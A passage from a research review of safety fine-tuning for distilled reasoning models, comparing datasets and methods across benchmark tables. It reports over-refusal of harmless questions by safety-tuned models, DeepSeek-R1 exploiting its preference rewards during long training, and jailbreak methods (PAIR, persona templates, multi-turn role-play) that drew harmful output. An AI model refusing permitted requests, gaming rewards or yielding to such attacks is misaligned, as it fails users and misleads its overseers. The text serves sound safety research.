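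The table shows each model before and after tuning. RealSafe-R1's harm score is its average StrongREJECT score on a scale from 0 to 1, and STAR-1's is the percentage of unsafe answers across four benchmarks. The reasoning averages are percentages and also come from different tests, so only changes within a column are comparable.

| Student | RealSafe-R1: harm | RealSafe-R1: reasoning | STAR-1: harm | STAR-1: reasoning |
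|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.62 → 0.00 | 40.8 → 38.8 | 64.2 → 9.7 | 44.2 → 43.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.44 → 0.00 | 59.5 → 58.5 | 54.6 → 6.7 | 60.4 → 57.4 |
| Llama 8B | 0.36 → 0.00 | 55.4 → 54.6 | 44.3 → 5.4 | 56.3 → 55.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.30 → 0.00 | 68.0 → 69.1 | 35.5 → 4.4 | 70.2 → 68.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.25 → 0.00 | 71.0 → 69.9 | 31.6 → 3.9 | 74.8 → 76.1 |

The averages above cover only mathematics, science and code. RealSafe-R1's published averages look slightly better because they also include TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness on which every model improved. Coding scores fell for all five RealSafe models, by 0.6 to 3.6 points, so safety tuning probably does cause a small loss in reasoning performance.

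STAR-1's filtering seems to have mattered more than dataset size. Training the Qwen 7B student on STAR-1's 1,000 examples brought its share of safe answers to 93.3%, compared with 83.9% for 1,000 lower-scoring examples and 70.6% for all 40,000 SafeChain examples.

### Why the losses differed so much

Part of the answer is that the teams used different learning rates and numbers of passes over the data. The learning rate sets how far each update moves a model's weights. Huang and colleagues used $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for five passes, which is ten times the rate for RealSafe-R1 ($5 \times 10^{-6}$, one pass) and five times the rate for STAR-1 ($10^{-5}$, five passes).

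Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, trained s1.1-7B on STAR-1's data at the higher learning rate. Its reasoning average fell from 57.8% to 40.7%, whereas DeepSeek's students had lost at most 3 points when trained on the same data. The models differ, so the learning rate may not explain the whole gap. But Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, varied the rate on a single model, DeepSeek's Qwen 7B student. Reasoning again fell markedly at high rates, and $5 \times 10^{-6}$ gave the best balance.

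The loss in reasoning accuracy also depends on the safety data. With identical settings, s1.1-32B lost more than four times as much reasoning accuracy when trained on DirectRefusal as when trained on the SafeChain subset. DirectRefusal trains a model to stop reasoning after a few fixed words, and this can carry over to mathematics. In one of Zhang, Loye and colleagues' tests, training on refusals with an empty reasoning trace cut the Qwen 32B student's MATH-500 score from 92.2% to 52.2%.

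Harsh training and unsuitable data seem to make each other worse. When Lee and colleagues trained three of DeepSeek's distilled models on DirectRefusal using LoRA, which freezes the original weights, reasoning scores fell by only 0.9 to 4.7 points, but the safety gains also shrank. The 1.5B model gave harmful answers to 82% of StrongREJECT requests before this training and 83% after.

Some of the measured drop in reasoning scores after safety tuning may not reflect lost reasoning ability. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 19.2% on MATH-500 in Xie and colleagues' tests and 65.2% in Wang and colleagues'. Such a large gap suggests that one of the set-ups marks answers down for something other than wrong mathematics, such as their format. Safety tuning could easily change the format too, which could lower scores even if the mathematics were still right.

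### Wavering before a refusal

A reasoning trace can be poor training material even when its final answer is safe. Zhang, Loye and colleagues wrapped 200 harmful questions in 20 jailbreak templates, collected R1's responses, and kept those that a classifier judged safe in both trace and answer. They trained four reasoning models on 1,000 of these responses plus 100 harmless examples. The results were poor. PAIR, an automated attack that keeps rewriting a request until the target complies, succeeded against the Qwen 7B student 66% of the time before tuning and 54% after.

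They found five risky patterns in the copied traces:

- The trace never recognises that the request is harmful.
- It wavers over the harmful request itself.
- It rejects the harmful request but wavers over the harmless-looking frame around it, such as a persona that the jailbreak asks the model to adopt.
- It adds harmful details while discussing the request.
- The answer contradicts the trace, for example by complying after the trace has decided to refuse.

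Wavering over the frame, which the researchers call weak vacillation, caused most of the harm to safety. The safety filter removed much of the other four patterns but missed weak vacillation, because such traces contain nothing overtly harmful, and their share doubled from 33% to 66%. In a test with 250 examples per condition, removing the other four patterns did not help. Removing weak vacillation as well cut the attack success rate from 45% to 21%.

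It makes sense that a small model would learn to play the persona from these traces. R1 considers doing so before it declines, and the student may learn the first step more readily than the second. The excuses in s1.1's traces worked in a similar way.

Filtering out all five patterns would have left only 6.6% of the data, so the researchers instead changed R1's prompt, instructing it to refuse immediately in the trace without looking for other ways to help, even for fictional requests. Averaged over the four models, PAIR's success rate was 13% after training on these traces, compared with 63% after training on the original ones and 26% with RealSafe-R1's prompt. Short traces from GPT-4o gave a similar rate (13.5%), and traces that followed a fixed checklist of harms gave a lower one (7%). Long deliberation therefore seems unnecessary for refusing this kind of request. Removing the trace worked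 on Qwen3-14B but not on DeepSeek's distilled models.

Each attack used only 50 harmful questions, so differences of a few points between the better methods are uncertain. The improved traces lowered the Llama 8B student's reasoning score by 5 points and Qwen3-14B's by 3, but hardly changed the scores of the other two models.

### Training on text unlike the model's own

By 2026, several teams had settled on the broader explanation that the safety tax arises because the safety examples come from another model and don't resemble what the student would write. Training on them shifts the student's whole style of output, including how it reasons about mathematics. Fraser and colleagues had found something similar for refusals, which models retained much better when they trained on their own answers.

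Xie and colleagues tested this with a method they call DGR, in which the student puts each trace and answer from the safety data into its own words and is then trained on the rewrites. If a rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or comments on the task instead of doing it, they use the original text. The table gives s1.1-7B's average reasoning score, which was 57.8% before safety tuning. R1-ACT is another set of about 1,000 safety examples.

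| Safety data | Original text | Rewritten by the student |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 |

After training on the rewritten text, 96% to 98% of the model's answers to three sets of harmful requests were safe, about the same as after training on the originals. In another test, with 600 DirectRefusal examples, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4% as the rewritten share increased from 0% to 100%. Rewriting helps, but the model still lost 9 to 16 points of accuracy. With a gentler method, a form of LoRA at a fifth of the learning rate, training on the rewritten data did not reduce reasoning accuracy (59.2%), and 98.7% of answers were safe.

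Lee and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form. Suppose a safety filter accepts a share $\alpha$ of a model's own answers to some prompt. Let $p$ be the model's distribution over answers, and let $p^{+}$ be the same distribution restricted to the accepted ones. Any training target $r$ made up only of accepted answers then satisfies

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,p) = -\log \alpha + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,p^{+}).$$

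The left side measures how far the target is from the model's current behaviour. The term $-\log\alpha$ is the unavoidable part of that distance, about 2.3 if the model answers safely one time in ten. The last term is zero only when the target consists of the model's own safe answers, in the proportions the model already produces them. A teacher's refusals add to the distance whenever they differ from those answers or proportions, regardless of the teacher's size.

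Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its reasoning ability, and their results are mixed. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B on safety data written by DeepSeek's 1.5B student, a model of similar size, its reasoning average fell by 22.6 points. That supports the explanation, although the DeepSeek student is also the weaker reasoner. But STAR-1's text was also far less probable under Qwen3-1.7B than the model's own safety text, and the reasoning average was 64.9% before training on it and 65.0% after. Unfamiliar text seems to raise the risk of the tax but isn't enough to cause it alone.

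### ThinkSafe, step by step

A model that complies with most harmful requests produces few refusals of its own to train on. Lee and colleagues get around this by telling the model to refuse while it generates the data. Their method, ThinkSafe, has five steps:

1. Take the harmful and harmless prompts from SafeChain and freeze a copy of the reasoning model.
2. Put an instruction before each harmful prompt, saying that the prompt is harmful and the model should refuse. The frozen copy then writes a trace and a refusal.
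3. Have the frozen copy answer the harmless prompts with no added instruction, so that the data also contains ordinary helpful answers.
4. Discard every response that Llama-Guard judges unsafe.
5. Delete the instruction from the remaining examples and fine-tune the model on them for three passes, so that it learns to refuse without being told.

Deleting the instruction is the same technique as the prompt erasing used to train Orca 2 and Phi-4-reasoning, except that here the same model is both teacher and student. The instruction also changes which refusals the model writes, so the data doesn't exactly match the ideal target in the formula above.

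The table gives percentages before and after ThinkSafe. "Harmless refused" is the share of XSTest's harmless questions that the model declined.

| Model | Harmful, HarmBench | Harmful, StrongREJECT | Harmless refused | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's Qwen 1.5B | 67.3 → 53.0 | 82.1 → 74.1 | 0.0 → 1.2 | 53.8 → 57.3 |
| DeepSeek's Qwen 7B | 57.0 → 40.2 | 63.6 → 41.9 | 1.2 → 0.4 | 69.2 → 69.6 |
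| DeepSeek's Llama 8B | 52.3 → 27.1 | 54.0 → 26.5 | 0.4 → 1.6 | 67.7 → 67.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.0 → 9.1 | 4.5 → 0.3 | 0.4 → 1.2 | 76.1 → 78.4 |

All four models maintained their reasoning performance. Harmful answers fell by a much larger proportion in Qwen3-8B than in DeepSeek's three students, the smallest of which still answered three quarters of StrongREJECT's requests. The method assumes that a model already has some safety knowledge to draw out. Lee and colleagues warn that this may not hold for models built on a base model without safety training, and all three DeepSeek students were built on such base models.

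ThinkSafe's advantage over the earlier datasets is harder to judge because Lee and colleagues trained every method with LoRA. In their tests, the Qwen 7B student gave harmful answers to 48% of StrongREJECT's requests after training on STAR-1. Wang and colleagues, who updated all the weights, had reduced that to 1%. A developer who cares mostly about plain harmful requests might still prefer STAR-1 with full fine-tuning.

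### OPSA: correcting the model as it writes

ThinkSafe's examples are the model's own text, but they stay fixed while the model changes. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* that this leaves a second source of the tax. Their method, OPSA, uses on-policy distillation like the second phase of Qwen3's recipe, but the teacher is a frozen copy of the model itself. The copy receives each harmful prompt with a safety instruction added. The model being trained answers without that instruction, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the copy's. Harmless prompts get a different instruction that encourages helpful answers.

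The loss is close to zero at tokens where the two sets of probabilities agree, so those tokens barely change the model's weights. On harmful prompts, the probabilities differ mostly in the first ten tokens of the response, especially at openings such as "Sure" and "Here". OPSA therefore concentrates its changes where the model starts to comply or refuse, while ordinary SFT counts every token of a long trace equally.

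The method depends on a good instruction. Fu and colleagues wrote 30 candidates and chose the one that most often turned the frozen model's unsafe answers into safe ones. In a comparison of three instructions on three models, the instructions that did this more often also produced safer models after training.

These percentages are for DeepSeek's 1.5B student, and every method updated all of its weights. The safety score is 100 minus the average of the five error rates below it. WildBenign is a set of harmless prompts from WildJailbreak.

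| Measure | Untuned | SafeChain | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score | 55.8 | 68.3 | 69.2 | 78.1 |
| Harmful, HarmBench | 88.2 | 62.7 | 39.9 | 25.0 |
| Harmful, StrongREJECT | 80.3 | 47.0 | 57.5 | 47.3 |
| Harmful, WildJailbreak | 51.4 | 43.5 | 28.6 | 24.7 |
| Harmless refused, XSTest | 0.8 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| Harmless refused, WildBenign | 0.5 | 3.0 | 27.0 | 8.7 |
| Reasoning average | 61.2 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 60.9 |

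OPSA raised the student's safety score by 22 points and lowered its reasoning score by only 0.3. The safety score was 8.85 points above ThinkSafe's, OPSA's largest lead on any of the five models tested, and about a third of that lead came from refusing fewer harmless requests. The tuned student still gave harmful answers to a quarter of HarmBench's requests and almost half of StrongREJECT's, where it did no better than SafeChain. The larger Llama 8B student was much safer after tuning, with a safety score of 93.1, but its reasoning score fell by 1.2 points.

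OPSA beat ThinkSafe by an average of 4.0 points on safety and 3.0 on reasoning across five models. Fu and colleagues credit on-policy training, but OPSA also used a carefully chosen instruction, and they don't report giving ThinkSafe the same one. OPSA nearly always resisted attacks that start the model's answer for it, which fits the focus on early tokens. It did worse than ThinkSafe against PAIR on three of the five models.

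On-policy training is also slow. When Lee and colleagues tried a similar method on Qwen3-0.6B, it took 37.2 hours, compared with about 3 for ThinkSafe, including data generation. The slower method's average error rate was less than a point lower. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own outputs, and *SAVeR²* (2026) adds it after a supervised warm-up to avoid weakening the model's reasoning.

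### Harmless requests refused, harmful aims missed

Over-refusal is often a larger cost of this tuning than lost reasoning. DeepSeek's Llama 8B student appears in most of these studies. The table gives the percentage of XSTest's harmless questions that it refused:

| Safety data or method | Tested by | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | Lee and colleagues | 0.4 | 50.0 |
| RealSafe-R1 | Zhang, Zeng and colleagues | 6.8 | 35.6 |
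| STAR-1 | Lee and colleagues | 0.4 | 12.0 |
| Improved R1 traces | Zhang, Loye and colleagues | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| SafeChain | Lee and colleagues | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| ThinkSafe | Lee and colleagues | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| OPSA | Fu and colleagues | 0.1 | 0.0 |

RealSafe-R1 did far worse on the smaller students. Its 7B model refused 98.0% of the harmful questions, but it also refused 88.8% of the harmless ones, up from 8.4%. Its perfect StrongREJECT score is therefore weak evidence that it can tell harmful questions from harmless ones. The 32B model distinguished them much better, refusing 81.0% of the harmful questions and 18.8% of the harmless ones. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues describe the rise in refusals across their models as slight, which is hard to reconcile with the 7B figures.

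Very small safety sets can have the same effect. Xie and colleagues found that tuning s1.1-7B on ten STAR-1 examples made 98% of its answers to harmful requests safe, but the model then refused about 70% of XSTest's harmless questions, up from none before the tuning. Safe-s1.1 may have the same problem, since its safety examples came from the same set.

Adding harmless examples to the safety data can reduce over-refusal. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write harmless variants of STAR-1's requests and added up to 915 of them to the data. Averaged over two student models, over-refusal fell from 31% to 22%, while unsafe answers rose from 6% to 10%. When Zhang, Loye and colleagues left out their 100 harmless examples, over-refusal rose from at most 12% to as much as 54.7%. But those examples came from XSTest, and over-refusal was measured on the remaining XSTest questions, which made the test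 easy.

XSTest can also miss the problem. After ThinkSafe, DeepSeek's 1.5B student refused under 1% of XSTest's harmless questions but 27% of WildBenign's.

Safety-tuned models can also make the opposite error and answer harmful requests that don't look harmful. In a February 2026 test, two safety-tuned models refused every direct harmful request, but 18% of one model's answers and 45% of the other's were unsafe when the harmful aim had to be inferred. This gap is unsurprising given how these datasets are built. For example, RealSafe-R1's prompts all have an obvious harmful aim, and its instructions to R1 were to follow the user's demand strictly whenever no clear risk appeared. A student model can fit that data by learning which words signal danger. It would then refuse a question about killing a Python process but answer a dangerous question that avoids those words.

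## Preference tuning and reinforcement learning as the last stage: Phi-3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss

Supervised safety tuning gives a model good answers to copy. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning also train on bad answers, making them less likely, and developers usually apply these methods last. These methods may add little for plain harmful requests. In one comparison on DeepSeek's Qwen 7B student, the best supervised and reinforcement methods both cut harmful answers on StrongREJECT to 1% or less. The best reinforcement method produced much safer reasoning traces, but it also made the model refuse 42% of XSTest's harmless questions until its developers added harmless prompts to training.

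### Phi-3: testing and retraining in rounds

Microsoft released Phi-3 in April 2024, in sizes of 3.8, 7 and 14 billion parameters. It had released the previous model, Phi-2, without RLHF. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes how Microsoft made the new models safer through what it called a "break-fix" cycle:

1. Collect safety examples, partly from public datasets, with some answers regenerated by GPT-4.
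2. Mix them with ordinary examples and train the model with SFT and then DPO.
3. Score the candidate models on safety and general quality.
4. Pass the best candidates to a separate red team, which tries direct requests, jailbreaks and long conversations.
5. Create new training examples to address the failures, and start again.

Microsoft used unwanted outputs as the rejected answers in the DPO step, according to the *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024). Neither document describes a reward model, so Phi-3 apparently was not trained with RLHF in the strict sense either.

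The table shows the percentage of XSTest's 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts that each model refused:

| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 75.0 | 23.2 |
| Phi-3-small (7B) | 96.5 | 26.4 |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 79.0 | 12.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 81.5 | 2.4 |

Phi-2 refused only three of the harmful prompts. The Phi-3 models refused most of them, but they also refused many harmless ones. Phi-3-medium refused 31 harmless prompts, while Meta's Llama 3 refused six and also refused slightly more of the harmful ones. Microsoft used the same safety datasets for all three Phi-3 models, with slightly more samples for the larger two, so the training recipe alone doesn't determine which prompts a model refuses.

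Microsoft also ran the automated conversations it had used to test Orca 2. On requests to continue harmful content, the defect rate was 2.9% for Phi-2 and between 0.3% and 1.0% for the Phi-3 models. On jailbreaks, it was 15.0% for Phi-2 and 10.7% to 12.3% for Phi-3. These gaps are modest, given that Phi-2 refuses almost nothing and the Phi-3 models refuse most harmful prompts. A low defect rate in such conversations is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned to refuse, which further weakens the case that Orca 2's low rates for hateful and sexual content came from its teachers.

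Several rounds of the cycle cut harmful content by 75% on average on the red team's prompts. Microsoft gives the before-and-after rates for each type of harm only in a chart, and warns that the rates are inflated because the red team wrote the prompts to provoke harmful answers. Some of the training data targeted problems the red team had reported, so the reduction may be smaller on new prompts.

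The 75% figure covers SFT and DPO together, so DPO's share is unknown. It might even have been negative, since Tülu 3's safety scores fell during DPO.

The cycle also left gaps. When the red team tested a later model, Phi-3.5-MoE, in four languages, it typically refused direct requests and resisted common jailbreaks. But when the team used a role-playing game spread over several turns, the model produced sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in all four languages.

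### How DeepSeek-R1's safety reward worked

DeepSeek came closer to standard RLHF, because the final stage of R1's training used reward models. The company trained one for safety on 106,000 prompts with model responses labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. This model scored each response individually. A second reward model, for helpfulness, was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek used its own V3 chat model, rather than human annotators, to pick the better answer in each pair.

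*DeepSeek-R1* gives the total reward as a sum:

$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{language}}.$$

The reasoning reward comes from checking answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and code. The general reward combines a reward for correct formatting with a score from one of the two reward models, chosen by whether the prompt belongs to the safety or the helpfulness dataset. The language reward is the share of words in the trace that are in the intended language.

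The safety model doesn't score mathematics problems, so reasoning and safety rarely compete over the same response, although they share the same weights.

DeepSeek trained R1 with an algorithm called GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt. In R1's first reinforcement learning stage, the model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the second stage kept most of the same settings. If the answers earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, answer $i$ has the advantage

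$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 12 of the 16 answers to a harmful request are refusals with a reward of 1, and the other four are compliant answers with a reward of 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each refusal has an advantage of about 0.58 and each compliant answer about −1.73.

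If all 16 answers comply and receive the same reward, each has zero advantage and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a refusal only if the model already refuses some of the time, which is a good reason to begin with SFT.

DeepSeek used preference rewards, including the one for safety, in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage, because the model began to exploit these rewards when training went on longer. If each step still used 32 prompts, as in the first stage, those 400 steps covered about 12,800 prompts, shared among reasoning, helpfulness and safety.

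The stage clearly improved R1's general answers. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of which answers a judge prefers, rose from 62.1 to 87.6. DeepSeek's table of scores at each stage has no safety benchmark, so it doesn't show how much the safety reward affected R1's safety.

### R1 with and without the external filter

DeepSeek's online service runs R1 with an external filter that people who download the model don't get. The filter uses a list of keywords to flag risky conversations, and DeepSeek-V3 then checks each flagged conversation against written safety standards. The service can withdraw the answer based on that check.

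For its main safety test, DeepSeek wrote 1,120 questions in Chinese and English. GPT-4o judged each answer as unsafe, as a refusal, or as a safe answer that acknowledged the risk. DeepSeek then repeated the test with the questions wrapped in jailbreak templates. The table gives percentages:

| Model | Harmful, plain | Refused, plain | Harmful, jailbreak | Refused, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
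| R1 | 25.2 | 5.6 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| R1 with filter | 8.5 | 27.3 | 4.3 | 87.3 |
| V3 | 17.6 | 8.1 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| V3 with filter | 5.3 | 25.4 | 2.3 | 46.5 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 17.1 | 30.4 | 57.3 |

Nearly all of R1's protection against jailbreaks came from the filter. Without it, R1 was also less safe than V3, which DeepSeek trained from the same base model with separate SFT and reinforcement learning. The dedicated safety reward in R1's last training stage evidently didn't offset the other differences between the two models, such as R1's reasoning training.

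DeepSeek describes R1 as performing "exceptionally well" on questions about illegal behaviour. That description fits R1 with filtering, which gave unsafe answers to 6.6% of the questions. Without filtering, R1 gave unsafe answers to 28.9%, the highest rate of the six models compared.

On six public benchmarks, R1's average safety score was 95.0% with the filter and 85.9% without it. The unfiltered average is probably too high, because only HarmBench has a separate unfiltered score (35.0%, down from 89.3%) and the other five scores are the same in both averages. DeepSeek attributes the low HarmBench score to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics. But the unfiltered HarmBench score was 58.0% with the reasoning trace hidden, so much of the unsafe material seems to have been in the traces, although DeepSeek's safety reward had scored them too.

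DeepSeek's distilled students did not go through this last stage, but that probably explains less of their harmful answers than it first appears to. Even a student that copied the finished R1 perfectly would have answered a quarter of these plain questions and most of the jailbreaks harmfully.

### gpt-oss-20b and reasoning about written rules

OpenAI used deliberative alignment to train gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from 2025. The method's first stage is SFT on traces that apply a written safety policy. Developers delete the policy text before training, as Microsoft did with the guidelines for Phi-4-reasoning. The second stage is reinforcement learning with rewards from a judge model.

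In refusal tests by Yamaguchi and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b had a high refusal rate and the most consistent results of the four models. When they held the reasoning trace constant, its StrongREJECT score had an average standard deviation of 0.003 across repeated answers. Some of the prompts were borderline or came from a benchmark for over-refusal, so some of its refusals may have been mistakes.

They then took 32 prompts per model for which the outcome depended heavily on the trace. They cut each trace after the first sentence, then after the second, and so on, and had the model finish it ten times from each point. For DeepSeek's Llama 8B student, the outcome was mostly settled within the first few sentences. For gpt-oss-20b, it settled gradually over the whole trace.

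Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may teach a student to write text that looks like deliberation but doesn't fully work as deliberation. If so, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning might weigh a request more carefully than one that copied a teacher. The comparison can't establish this, because gpt-oss-20b is more than twice as large as the student and was also trained on explicit safety data. Qwen3-8B also had a relatively high refusal rate, even though it too was distilled.

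### Unsafe habits that survive both stages

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, applied the same recipe to six small chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Seven reasoning models, most of them distilled from a DeepSeek model, generated reasoning traces for harmful prompts from STAR-1's larger collection. The chat models went through SFT on these traces, then reinforcement learning with rewards from Llama-Guard.

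Larger teachers gave safer answers themselves but did not reliably produce safer students, and the differences between teachers persisted after reinforcement learning. Weak teachers also greatly reduced students' general ability. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen student lost about half its score on mathematics and knowledge tests after training on traces from DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model.

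The students were also inconsistent. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful request, many requests that had drawn an unsafe answer on a single try got safe answers more than half the time. The unsafe answers tended to be closer than the safe ones to what the student would have written before safety training. The training had changed the student's token probabilities, and its activations at the end of the answer, less on unsafe answers than on safe ones.

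They used this pattern to choose between answers. The student writes eight, and the system keeps the one whose activations differ most from the starting model's. This table shows the relative reduction in each rate:

| Measure | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, DAN (jailbreaks collected from users) | 28.2% | 21.9% |
| Harmful, WildJailbreak | 31.3% | 35.3% |
| Harmful, StrongREJECT | 35.4% | 48.0% |
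| Correct, GSM8K | 7.6% | 5.3% |
| Correct, MMLU (general knowledge) | 11.4% | 9.7% |

The loss on MMLU is larger than the "minimal" loss the paper's abstract describes, and generating eight answers to every request takes a lot of compute. The method is more interesting as a way to diagnose the problem. It worked about as well after reinforcement learning as before, so reinforcement learning had apparently not removed the old habits. It did almost nothing on models with ordinary instruction tuning, which suggests that this kind of inconsistency arises when a student learns to reason about safety.

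Similarity to the starting model doesn't prove that the unsafe answers come from that model. The safety tests also used Llama-Guard as the judge, the same model that supplied the reward. The results would therefore omit any unsafe answers that Llama-Guard can't detect, and the students may be less safe than they appear.

The training still lowered the success rate of the automated attack PAIR, from 68% to 18% against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but only from 88% to 68% against a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is larger than any of these student models and was not in the study, so it may not share their weakness.

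### SAVeR²: separate rewards for the trace and the answer

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, applied reinforcement learning directly to three of DeepSeek's students. They argue that a single score for the safety of a whole response is too crude, because a model can earn it without assessing the request properly. They had GPT-4o score four things separately and added up the results:

- whether the trace recognises that the request is harmful
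- whether the trace and the answer are both free of harmful content
- whether the trace and the answer agree
- whether the answer offers safe, useful advice along with the refusal

Training starts with SFT on 100 examples to teach the model the format. The researchers then choose prompts of medium difficulty for that model, so that its answers to the same prompt are likely to earn different rewards, which GRPO needs. During reinforcement learning, they mix in mathematics, code and general questions, each with its own reward.

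To protect reasoning, they also change the safety updates. Let $g_s$ and $g_r$ be the gradients for the safety and reasoning examples, which determine how each set would move the model's weights. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, the method removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0, \langle g_s, g_r \rangle)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r.$$

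For example, if $g_r = (1, 0)$ and $g_s = (-1, 2)$, the result is $(0, 2)$, which keeps all of the safety update except the part that would have undone the reasoning update.

Sun and colleagues prove that a small enough step in the new direction can't reduce the reasoning reward. Real steps aren't infinitely small, so the proof also allows for a loss that grows with the square of the step size. In practice, the method also gives the least protection to the reasoning skills most at risk, because it keeps more of the safety update by comparing it only with the reasoning examples that conflict with it least.

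The method mostly preserved reasoning performance. For the Qwen 7B student, the average over mathematics, coding and knowledge tests fell only from 65.5% to 64.8%, and the averages for the 1.5B and 14B students rose slightly. But the 7B model solved 56 of the 166 LiveCodeBench problems, down from 66, so the paper's statement that the method effectively eliminates the safety tax is too strong.

### Supervised and reinforcement methods on the same student

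Sun and colleagues also tested other safety methods on the same students, which gives a direct comparison of SFT and reinforcement learning. DPO, PPO and GRPO are general-purpose algorithms, which they ran with a single signal for whether a response was safe. AlphaAlign is an earlier and deliberately simple reinforcement learning method for safety. BSA is a benchmark that checks whether a reasoning trace handles risk properly. These percentages are for the Qwen 7B student:

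| Method | Type | Harmful, StrongREJECT | Harmful, WildJailbreak | Safe traces, BSA | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | – | 47.9 | 46.8 | 24.6 | 65.5 |
| STAR-1 | SFT | 1.0 | 10.4 | 45.4 | 61.5 |
| RealSafe-R1 | SFT | 0.2 | 1.8 | 54.9 | – |
| DPO | Preference tuning | 8.3 | 5.2 | 29.4 | – |
| PPO | Reinforcement | 1.6 | 1.6 | 46.0 | 62.1 |
| GRPO | Reinforcement | 8.0 | 0.8 | 27.3 | 61.8 |
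| AlphaAlign | Reinforcement | 13.4 | 4.8 | 13.0 | 60.0 |
| SAVeR² | SFT, then reinforcement | 1.0 | 1.6 | 77.9 | 64.8 |

On plain requests, the two SFT datasets did at least as well as any reinforcement method. STAR-1 was weaker on disguised requests, but RealSafe-R1, whose training data included jailbreaks, nearly matched the best method. RealSafe-R1 also had a better average score across all the safety tests than DPO, PPO and GRPO, on both the 7B and 14B students. Reinforcement learning itself doesn't seem to make these models safer than good supervised data does.

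AlphaAlign did poorly here, and it lowered the 14B student's general ability score by nine points. The developers of a rival method reported these scores, and they may not have found the best settings for AlphaAlign.

The choice of reward made a bigger difference than the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning. SAVeR² uses the same algorithm as GRPO, but its share of safe traces was almost three times as high. When Sun and colleagues removed the reward for avoiding harmful content, the share of harmful answers on WildJailbreak rose from 1.6% to 33.6%.

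SAVeR²'s safety scores in the table match those of a version trained without harmless prompts, which refused 42% of XSTest's harmless questions. A version trained with harmless prompts refused 10%, compared with 30% for STAR-1 and 61% for RealSafe-R1, but its harmful-response rate on WildJailbreak rose to 4.4%. The version trained with harmless prompts looks better for most uses, but the general-ability scores are for the version trained without them.

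It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the 100-example warm-up and how much from reinforcement learning. In the rows labelled SFT, which appear to describe the models after the warm-up, the 7B student still answered 43.1% of StrongREJECT's requests harmfully, so nearly all of its improvement came from reinforcement learning. But the 1.5B student's rate had already fallen from 67.1% to 10.5%. With the paper's settings (one pass, in batches of 128), the warm-up amounts to a single update at a low learning rate. Such a large change from one update would be surprising, and the paper doesn't explain it.

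A developer may not need human labels or a strong grader for this kind of training. When Qwen2.5-7B replaced GPT-4o as the grader, the 7B student's harmful-response rate was 2% on StrongREJECT and 3% on WildJailbreak. The grader's own rates on those tests were 15% and 40%. However, the grader used scoring guidelines that another model had written in advance for each prompt.

Sun and colleagues also trained the full R1 this way. Its share of safe traces on BSA rose from 38.0% to 73.0%, and its MMLU score fell by 1.3 points. The traces, at least, could therefore be made much safer than R1's original safety reward had made them.

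The comparison doesn't hold the training data fixed, so the differences between methods may partly reflect their different prompts. A fairer test would give both methods the same prompts and graders. One copy of the student would train with reinforcement learning, and the other would fine-tune on its own highest-scoring answers. If the second copy did as well, developers could save a lot of computing time. ThinkSafe, which works in a similar way, took about a seventh as long as the reinforcement learning that Lee and colleagues compared it with.

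## Official and company claims that distilled models lack safeguards

In 2026, the safety of distilled models became an issue in US policy. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, accused Chinese companies of training their own models on Claude's answers without permission. It said in February that such models "lack necessary safeguards". Government tests have since found weak safeguards in several of the accused companies' models. But one of those models refused most openly malicious requests, and none of the tests shows that distillation caused the weaknesses.

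In this debate, Anthropic uses "distillation" to cover having Claude grade another model's answers or write practice tasks for reinforcement learning, as well as copying Claude's text. The accused companies' main models are also far larger than the student models in most safety studies. Results from small models fine-tuned on reasoning traces may therefore not carry over to the companies' models.

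### What Anthropic and the US agencies said about safety

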